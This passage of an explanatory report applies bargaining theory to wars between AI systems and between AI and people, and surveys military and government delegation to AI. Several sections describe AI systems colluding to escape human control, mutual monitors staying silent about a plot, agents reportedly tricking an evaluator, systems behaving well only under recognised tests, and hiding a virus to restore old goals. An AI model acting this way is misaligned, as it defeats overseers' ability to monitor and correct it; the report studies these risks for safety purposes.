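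Powell adds a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Suppose each side has to spend 0.06 every period on forces that deter the other. That leaves 0.88 of the strait's value to share each period, or 8.8 over all periods. War would take 1 from the total of 10, but the winner would have nobody left to deter, so 9 would remain. No division of 8.8 can give both sides as much as they expect from a war that leaves 9. An expensive enough AI arms race could give both powers the same reason to end it by force.

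### Stakes, commitments and preferences

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), the AI researcher Clifton extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence by adding cases in which the two sides fail to coordinate or one of them doesn't regard conflict as a loss. Clifton considers the extended list complete for rational agents, apart from a few implausible cases.

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can often pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue for another. They can also take turns or draw lots, and mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell concludes that a dispute over an indivisible prize is a commitment problem, because the difficulty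 is getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result.

A prize that brings military power is harder to bargain over. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Forts on a strait also bring military power, and so do the chips that train military AI. Fearon adds that war is likely only if the smallest possible concession shifts power by a large amount. A rival can hand over chips a few at a time, so in principle they should be easier to bargain over than a single fort, but a breakthrough in how to use them may be harder to divide.

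Incompatible commitments are a failure of coordination. In the first example, the bargaining range gave the North between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose each side must decide whether to commit itself to a firm demand before learning the other's choice. A firm North accepts no less than 0.65, and a firm South lets the North have no more than 0.55. If only one side is firm, it gets its demand. If neither is, they settle on 0.6 for the North. If both are, they fight, which is worth 0.5 to the North and 0.3 to the South. A firm side therefore gets 0.05 more than a flexible one if the other side is flexible, and 0.05 less if the other is firm. So each side has reason to be firm whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to be flexible. If both think so, they go to war, even though each demand was reasonable and neither side misjudged its strength.

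AI systems might be able to use software to make binding promises that states can't make in treaties. That would help with shifting power, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Clifton warns that it could make the problem worse, because a system that can bind itself firmly can also bind itself to the wrong demand. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or build trustworthy successors, and one that paused to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals.

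The remaining causes lie in what the systems want. Complete spite removes the bargaining range, and even moderate spite shrinks it considerably. Suppose each side values its own result minus half of its rival's. The North still loses 0.1 by fighting, but it now counts the South's loss of 0.1 as a gain of 0.05. Concessions are also worse for the North, because they benefit a rival it wants to do badly. The range therefore shrinks from 0.5 to 0.7 to about 0.57 to 0.63, a third of its former width. With so few deals available, private information and mistaken commitments are much more likely to cause a war.

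Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one they prefer. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to make one. Such preferences could come from competitive training, or from human data if a system copied biases that people would reject on reflection. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would see no downside at all to conflict, so milder versions of these preferences seem to be the more realistic worry.

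Knowing the causes of war is not enough to predict which disputes will end in it. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Most disputes involve secrets and some shift in power, and most end peacefully. So the theory can be used to identify what would make bargaining more likely to fail, but not to estimate how likely it is to fail.

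### From war with humanity to war between AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. He argues that information failures, power shifts and a lack of shared limits would all be unusually severe in such a war.

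Neither side would have a good way to estimate its odds of winning a war. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, researchers can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein thinks many people would probably be overconfident because they regard AI as a tool and would not imagine that it could win or that they should negotiate with it.

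Power would also be shifting towards AI, perhaps in jumps, since some abilities have appeared suddenly as developers trained larger models. Many possible deals would shift power too. AI systems would be much weaker in every later dispute if they accepted an off-switch, while letting them improve themselves, even within limits, would weaken people.

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread once it had begun. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars using focal points, conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect. Coastlines, national borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons have all served as focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side can therefore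 expect to benefit from holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Between human enemies, that expectation exists partly because both sides have cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AI systems might have neither, and would be immune to biological weapons. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without harming the residents.

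Much of the argument about information also applies to a war between two AI systems. Their abilities would be just as hard to measure, and neither would have a record of earlier wars. Systems trained by similar methods on similar data might disagree less about the odds of winning, but they could also share mistakes. Human overconfidence would still matter wherever ministers made the final decision.

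Power would shift differently between two AI systems than in Goldstein's war, where one side improves while the other stays much the same. Both systems would be improving, so the balance might remain steady, or the lead might change hands several times. A limit on self-improvement would also be easier to accept if it bound both equally, provided that each could check on the other.

The argument about focal points changes most when both sides are AI systems. Two AI systems would have much in common, including data centres, power stations and the territory of the states they served, so they should find it easier to agree on limits on fighting with each other than with people. But those limits would protect whatever the systems valued, so two systems that cared little for human life could reliably spare each other's data centres and have no similar reason to spare a town.

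### Whether AI could make a preventive war worth fighting

The powers closest to advanced AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which would make a preventive war far more destructive. In the example of the falling North, suppose each side's losses from fighting were more than 6 instead of 0.5. War now would then be worth less than 1 to the North. Peace would be worth at least 1, because the North would hold the strait in the first period even if the South took all of it later. The North would therefore have no reason to attack, however fast its power was falling.

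Rendall and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to doubt that either country would start such a war. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, is more sceptical. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

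However, Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state might take that risk again if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

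In his own chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon doubts that AI could provide a decisive advantage of this kind. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-controlled drones. To be safe, the attacker would need to block every way of delivering a bomb, including smuggling one into its cities in advance, while the defender kept looking for new ways. The defender would have many options even without advanced AI. Fearon concludes that being first to build such AI is unlikely to bring a military advantage large enough to justify panic or a preventive attack. He does expect trouble if AI weakens a state's current ability to retaliate, because the arms race to restore that ability would carry its own risks.

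Others worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon objects that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and defend against none of them. Rendall and colleagues, discussing superintelligence that escapes human control, reply that a danger can be likely even when it is hard to picture, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points seem fair. Fearon's is a good reason for a government not to start a war over a capability that nobody has demonstrated, while the reply is a good reason not to treat nuclear deterrence as permanent.

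Deterrence could also fail even if the weapons still worked. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis, and a North that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that was really about to lose it. Fearon's reassurance concerns states that use AI, and he writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. Nuclear weapons deter those who would see the loss of a city as a harm, and an AI system that had taken over a state's decisions might not see it that way.

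## The argument that advanced AI systems would settle peacefully

Advanced AI systems might be able to overcome the private information and commitment problems that lead states into war. An AI system could let a rival read its code, or hand over copies of itself for the rival to test. It could also build a successor that was unable to break a promise, or rewrite its own goal to include part of its rival's. Human leaders can't open their minds for inspection or bind the governments that come after them.

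On this view, the danger of war falls as AI systems become more capable, because both sides can foresee that a war would be wasteful and want to avoid it. Researchers have proved mathematically that several of the mechanisms needed for a peaceful settlement would work under certain conditions. Most doubts are about whether real systems would meet those conditions, and whether they would do so in time.

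### Programs that read each other

Suppose each power must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold its missile batteries back or move them forward. The table gives made-up payoffs, with the North's first.

| | South holds back | South advances |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North advances | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the South does, the North gets 1 more by advancing, and the same is true for the South. Both therefore advance and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides advancing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

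Now suppose each power submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, holds back if the other program is an exact copy and advances otherwise. If both powers submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If the North submits anything else, the South's program advances and the North gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, so the two programs form what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea behind CliqueBot back to 1984.

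CliqueBot is brittle, because two copies that differ only in a variable name would advance on each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program called DupocBot, which holds back if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will hold back against it, and otherwise advances. No rival can exploit DupocBot, because the proof guarantees that the rival will hold back.

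When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, but Critch and other researchers showed that both copies hold back if they can search for long enough proofs. The result uses a version of Löb's theorem. If a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both copies hold back". If there is a proof of X, both copies will find it and hold back, which makes X true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can also prove X. Both copies find that proof and hold back.

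A program can also simulate its rival instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulated each other would normally never finish, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a way to make them stop. Each program chooses peace immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and every program in the chain copies the peaceful choice made at the end. This works even when the programs are too complicated to prove anything about. With three players, though, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the programs need another mechanism to keep the number of simulations from growing exponentially.

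Binding code could also prevent a war that a declining power starts out of fear. The North in the earlier example attacked because nobody could make a stronger South keep a promise to leave the North 0.7 of the strait forever. If the South could build that promise into its next system, peace would be worth 7 to the North and war 6.5.

But programs that can read each other's code may still fight. If both always advance, neither gains by holding back alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments in which successful programs spread through a population, and found that letting programs learn more about their opponents led to more cooperation. These were simple programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, so the experiments support the logic of the argument more than any forecast about trained AI systems.

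### Revealing a secret only to a safe rival

A state that could prove its strength may still have a reason to hide it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example that fits the strait, though the numbers here are not from the paper. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1, and the South's forces are either weak or strong. The North would win with probability 0.7 against weak forces and 0.4 against strong ones, and it thinks there is a one in four chance that they are strong. A weak South would accept 0.2 of the strait, but a strong one would insist on 0.5. As when the South's losses were hidden, demanding 0.8 is worth more to the North on average than demanding 0.5 (0.675 against 0.5), so it demands 0.8, and a strong South goes to war.

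The strong South could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The North won't risk a surprise attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. If a successful attack would take 0.2 from the South, opening its bases would leave it with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 that war is worth to it, so it keeps them closed and fights.

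DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reads the other's program and then determines what to reveal and how to act. The South's program reveals everything if the North's program is bound to divide the strait according to the true odds and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the North. If both programs comply, the North learns that the South is strong, and the two sides can settle on 0.4 for the North and 0.6 for the South, which gives each side 0.1 more than war would.

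They proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could get while the other was punishing it, including every outcome that wastes nothing. They present the result as an upper limit on cooperation between extremely transparent agents, and wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked these abilities. The North would also have to keep the secret from reaching a general or a second AI system that had made no promise.

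Some systems might prefer to remain hard for others to read. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. A system known to be unable to lie would announce its castle's strength whenever the castle was strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it would lose the castle half the time. The attacker wouldn't believe a system that could lie, so it would always raid that system's fields. If losing the castle is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 2, the system that can't lie loses 5 on average, while the one that can lie loses 2.

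### Less destructive ways for bargaining to fail

Even two systems with no secrets have to choose among many possible deals. In the first example of the strait, both sides preferred a deal to war if it gave the North a share between 0.5 and 0.7. An equal split would give it 0.5, a split by military odds would give it 0.6, and a split by shipping traffic might give it 0.68. Each is arguably fair, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one over the others.

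A safe Pareto improvement avoids this choice. It is a change to the way two sides bargain that leaves both at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. They might agree, for example, to accept the result of a simulated war if their talks failed. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could keep their demands and add a clause to their programs under which each will try to take over without doomsday devices if the other program has the same clause and the talks fail. They would still fight, but they wouldn't use doomsday devices to destroy what they were fighting over.

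A surrogate goal is a goal added to a system to draw threats away from what its builders value. The South might build its system to give very slightly more weight to the loss of an uninhabited rock than to the bombing of its main port, and to concede just as much to protect either. The North would then do better to threaten the rock, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5. Both therefore refuse to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth only 3, although they can't both be right. In the example, the players instead write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, after committing to a milder result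 for each combination of answers.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The new game halves every payoff and adds 2.5. This leaves every comparison between choices unchanged, so the players should choose exactly as before, and neither can end up worse off. Part of the improvement comes from the second player conceding completely, which that player would never normally do. The concession is worth 8 to the first player, who then gives some of it back. If both write "dare", a random draw leads to a real crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise to both swerving, so a crash is less likely than before but still possible.

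Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if the players can trade with an outside party, improvements of this kind exist for almost any game that isn't constant-sum, so fully spiteful systems would be the hardest to help.

Making failure less harmful can also encourage tougher demands. In the earlier example of firm and flexible demands, a firm side did 0.05 better than a flexible one against a flexible rival and 0.05 worse against a firm one, because two firm sides went to war. If two firm sides simulated the war instead of fighting it, they would get 0.6 and 0.4 on average. A firm side would then do 0.05 better than a flexible one against either kind of rival, so both sides would always be firm. This does no harm as long as both accept the simulation, but if one refuses, their demands are incompatible and they fight a real war.

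For this reason, the two sides must bargain as though failure were still as bad as before. DiGiovanni considers two versions of this condition. The first requires a system to demand what it would have demanded if its rival had not joined the agreement. The second requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would not join. A system that demands 60% from everyone meets the first version, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% from a rival it knew would not join.

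### What safe Pareto improvements assume

Both sides can benefit from an agreement that neither wants to sign. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each side would choose to take part. DiGiovanni's agenda sets out what still seems uncertain about those conditions.

The proofs assume that the two sides choose their commitments independently. In practice, the North might announce its commitment first in order to influence the South's. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds in that case, but wants to check it further.

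Each side must also believe that rivals outside the agreement won't bargain harder against those who join. The argument is that a system can refuse the milder fallback to any rival that bargains harder, so the rival would gain nothing by doing so. But a rival might know only that the system uses such agreements, not their exact terms, and bargain harder for that reason alone.

The most demanding assumption is that the North can verify both what the South's program will do and what it would have done if it had met a different program. Otherwise the North can't tell whether its offer to make failed bargaining less destructive led the South to demand more. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid this requirement, because the South would only have to show that it had changed its system's goal and left the bargaining to that system.

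The two sides may also prefer different improvements. A simulated war is worth 0.6 of the strait to the North and a coin toss only 0.5, so they could argue about the fallback too. The 2024 paper partly solves this by having each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one. Under its assumptions, neither side ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. That would be much better than mutual destruction, but well short of a good deal for either side.

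### Merging two goals into one

Rival systems might not need to bargain if they came to share the same goal. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and another whose only goal is to make thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to value both products equally. Neither then has a reason to betray the other, and each expects more of its original product than if they had remained rivals.

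What each system gets depends on the formula for the merged goal. Suppose a tonne of steel makes 1 million paperclips or 1.1 million thumbtacks. If the merged goal is half the number of paperclips plus half the number of thumbtacks, the systems will make only thumbtacks, and the system that wanted paperclips will get none. If the goal is the product of the two numbers, they will divide the steel equally. A system that expected to win a war would also want more than half the weight in the formula, so choosing the weights brings back the original bargaining problem.

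The partners may disagree about facts as well as goals. Critch and Krueger note that a system serving several parties might have to represent their different beliefs explicitly to find a plan they all accept. For example, if the North and the South each trusted its own forecasts, they could agree to give more weight to whichever side forecast more accurately, because both would expect to gain.

A merger can also fail when a stronger system appears. In Miller and colleagues' example, the allies meet a third system that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first system has voluntarily changed its goal twice and now works against its original one. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that would be a loss under its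 original goal.

Merging suits the strait example less well than the other devices do. A system that faithfully served the northern government could not start working partly for the South without that government's permission, and few governments would give it. Systems that had already escaped human control would not need permission.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All these devices work only if a rival knows which program is really in charge. The North could hand over a program that would keep the deal and run a different one, or keep a second system offline until after the deal. A digital signature shows who sent a file, but not which file controls the missiles. To find that out, the South would need access to the North's computers and a way to look for hidden ones, and the same access would be very useful in an attack.

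Even genuine code can be impossible to understand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the theory of program equilibrium suits short, elegant programs, while developers build advanced AI by training large networks whose workings are obscure. Scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still understand little about how they produce its behaviour. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the map doesn't give the strength of every connection, whereas an AI system's owner has every number in its network. AI systems may also become much better than people at understanding one another's networks.

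A rival could instead run a copy of the system in thousands of invented crises and watch what it did. The rival wouldn't need to understand the network, but the copy might recognise the tests and behave well in them even if the system would behave badly in a real crisis.

Even a perfect inspection of a system's program might miss something outside it. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could sincerely change its goal after hiding a virus that would later restore the old one. It could also give itself false memories so that it no longer knew about the virus, in which case its promises would be honest but unreliable.

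Several AI systems could jointly build an arbiter, much more capable than any of them, to judge whether each intended to keep its agreements. If they all watched its construction, none could easily bias it in secret. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that the arbiter could cost more than the deals it made possible were worth. For two nuclear powers, though, avoiding a single war would presumably be worth the cost of a great deal of computing.

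The difficulty of verification might make it easier for AI systems to commit to cooperation than to extortion. A partner that expects to gain from a deal will help with a long and demanding inspection, but the target of a threat has no reason to help anyone prove that the threat is real. The exception is a crude automatic device, such as one that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack, because a rival can easily understand it and it is useful for little except threats.

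### Commitments made too early

This exception matters because crude commitments are likely to become available before sophisticated ones. DiGiovanni warns that, because verification takes time, two AI systems could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either learned that their demands were incompatible. Each could have promised to back down if it found that the other had already committed. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by committing to a high demand first, so both may prefer not to make it.

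*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early AI systems could be poor at making believable commitments even if they surpassed people in most other ways, and that their successors could redesign themselves to be more transparent. But a side that pauses to redesign itself may fall behind its rival. Both sides therefore face something close to the Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to install commitment devices, before they have the devices that could solve it.

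DiGiovanni thinks that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that developers or early systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war then left no one able to approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal that would have made the fighting less destructive. DiGiovanni proposes a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human.

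### Peace at human expense

A settlement between AI systems serves the objectives of the systems that make it. If each system is intent-aligned, it bargains for its principal's survival, among other things. People in a third country on the strait, with no system of their own, would have to rely on the goodwill of the other two countries.

If neither system cares about people, people can expect very little from a settlement under the bargaining model, because a party can insist only on what it would get by fighting. Suppose people had a 5% chance of defeating the two systems and would suffer damage worth 0.1 in the attempt. Fighting would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to them, so they would do better to accept a peaceful settlement that left them nothing.

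Critch and Krueger point out that people can't make the contents of their minds readable the way a computer can record its internal processes. AI systems that base their deals on proof might therefore trust one another and exclude people, who also decide more slowly and perhaps less well. Critch and Krueger propose research on when an AI system would have no reason to replace its human partner. In one approach, the system judges whether a particular person will cooperate by using a model of how that person makes decisions. Whether the person kept that role would then depend on the model's accuracy.

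Cooperation between AI systems can also be directed against people. Suppose developers use two systems to watch each other, and the systems have a plot to escape human control. The payoffs are the same as in the table of missile batteries, but "hold back" now means keeping quiet about the plot, and "advance" means reporting the other system. If the systems can't read each other's code, both will report, for the same reason that both powers moved their missiles forward, and this keeps people safe. If they can read each other's code, joint silence becomes an equilibrium.

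Duclaux and colleagues study transparency mainly because of this danger, and conclude that safety measures may depend on controlling what AI agents can learn about one another. They cite reports of 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. These agents shared a goal, so the incidents are weaker evidence about systems that serve rival powers. But rivals could conspire too. For example, the northern and southern systems might agree to stop obeying their governments on the same day, and cover for each other until then.

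The opposing view, which *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* also takes, is that rival AI systems would restrain one another. A system that wanted people to survive would have a good reason to report a plot against them, even if it could have joined safely. It could also insist on human survival as a condition of any settlement. A system that was indifferent to people would give up only the land and energy they needed, which might be a small loss compared with a war. So people might survive even if only one powerful system cared about them.

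This protection is much weaker if no system values people for their own sake and each reports its rivals only for advantage. Preventing such systems from reading each other would make a plot harder to arrange, but it would also remove the mechanisms that could keep them from fighting. Developers could try to build a narrow channel that lets each system verify only the other's military commitments. Rival governments would have to agree on the channel, and the systems might still find a way to conspire through it.

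## How states and armies hand decisions to AI

How AI systems handle their disputes matters only if people have given them the power to fight or to settle. As of late 2026, no government has publicly given an AI system the authority to start a war or launch a nuclear weapon. Armed forces use AI mainly to sort intelligence, find targets and prepare plans, and people decide whether to act on the results. Some weapons select their own targets, but only within an area and period that people have chosen. Civil governments have delegated much less to AI than some of their announcements suggest.

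### Finding targets and planning battles

The main American system for this work is Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and helps staff find and track targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. That saves effort, but it may leave staff with fewer independent sources to check Maven against.

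The Pentagon now wants AI to help run battles as well as find targets. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management. AI agents are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In June, Tucker (2026) described one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, along with continuing concerns about who governs software agents. In the uses officials have described, a commander decides whether to act on what the software proposes.

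*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, which greatly reduced the time that targeting took. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike is weaker evidence that AI chooses targets badly, because wrong intelligence can mislead human planners too. But a planner who spends a day on a target has more chances to notice that a building is a school.

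In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology arrived. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. But it doesn't support the claim, which supporters of AI targeting often argue, that AI will spare civilians by making strikes more accurate.

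### Weapons that select their own targets

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". A landmine kills without anyone's approval but makes no judgement. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fire at whatever it classifies as a missile. In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links, some drones let an operator pick a target on a screen and then steer themselves for the last stretch. The operator can't call the drone back after losing the link. UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones used in Libya in 2020 could attack without any link to an operator, although the investigators didn't establish whether anyone had died that way.

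A 2023 American directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a given action before the machine can take it. A commander who sent drones to destroy any tank in a certain valley for the next hour could arguably comply without seeing any of the targets.

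The rule is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memorandum made the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI.

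In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The command would be run by humans, who would buy and use large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. A future AI commander would then have far more weapons to control.

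Much less is public about China and Russia than about the United States. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Russia uses drones on a huge scale in Ukraine, but neither country publishes enough to show which decisions its software makes. Any ranking of the three countries by how much they delegate is therefore largely guesswork. American planners have the same problem, and may overestimate how much a rival has delegated and prepare for that.

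### Early warning and nuclear command

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to order or withhold the use of its nuclear weapons. In the United States, semi-automated radars and other sensors detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the data. The country is modernising the whole system, which raises the question of how much of the interpretation AI will do.

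Some of the proposed uses would probably make an accidental war less likely. Agahi describes software, under development at the arms company Northrop Grumman in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor, which matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology to combine data from many sources and find connections that analysts might miss. This last use is harder to judge, because deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires an understanding of the political situation, which Agahi thinks AI may lack.

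Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. Work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but the department gives higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. In most accounts, officers in a bunker would make the final decision.

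A promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons covers only the last step in the process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI used for intelligence, cyber operations and targeting could already influence how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of four incoming missiles, which an AI system has compiled from radar, satellite images and intercepted messages. Only the president can order a launch, but the president has no time to check the evidence, so how much control the president has depends on whether anyone else can check it.

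### Civil government

Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is the best-known case of a government apparently giving an AI system political office. Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella in September 2025 and promised that it would make public contracts "100% incorruptible". According to Firstpost, he also said that the power to award contracts would pass step by step from ministries to the AI platform.

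Diella held almost no power at the start. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella answered simple questions on a government website and that nothing suggested it had a real role in decisions. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so the decree that appointed the cabinet did not name Diella and instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

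Albania's economy minister has since said that the government aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026, Rama announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in a new procurement system, as 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported. Investigators are looking into suspected bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). If an AI system starts to award contracts, the people who configure it will have considerable power over the results.

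The United Arab Emirates has gone further, announcing in 2025 that AI would track how its laws affected society and suggest changes. Officials projected that this could speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. Under a government white paper of January 2026, the system would hold all the country's legislation, regulations and case law in machine-readable form, find gaps and contradictions, draft new laws for review and measure their effects. An authorised person would remain in command at every critical point, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. The AI would therefore have no power to make law, but the gaps it reported and the wording it proposed could shape what lawmakers considered.

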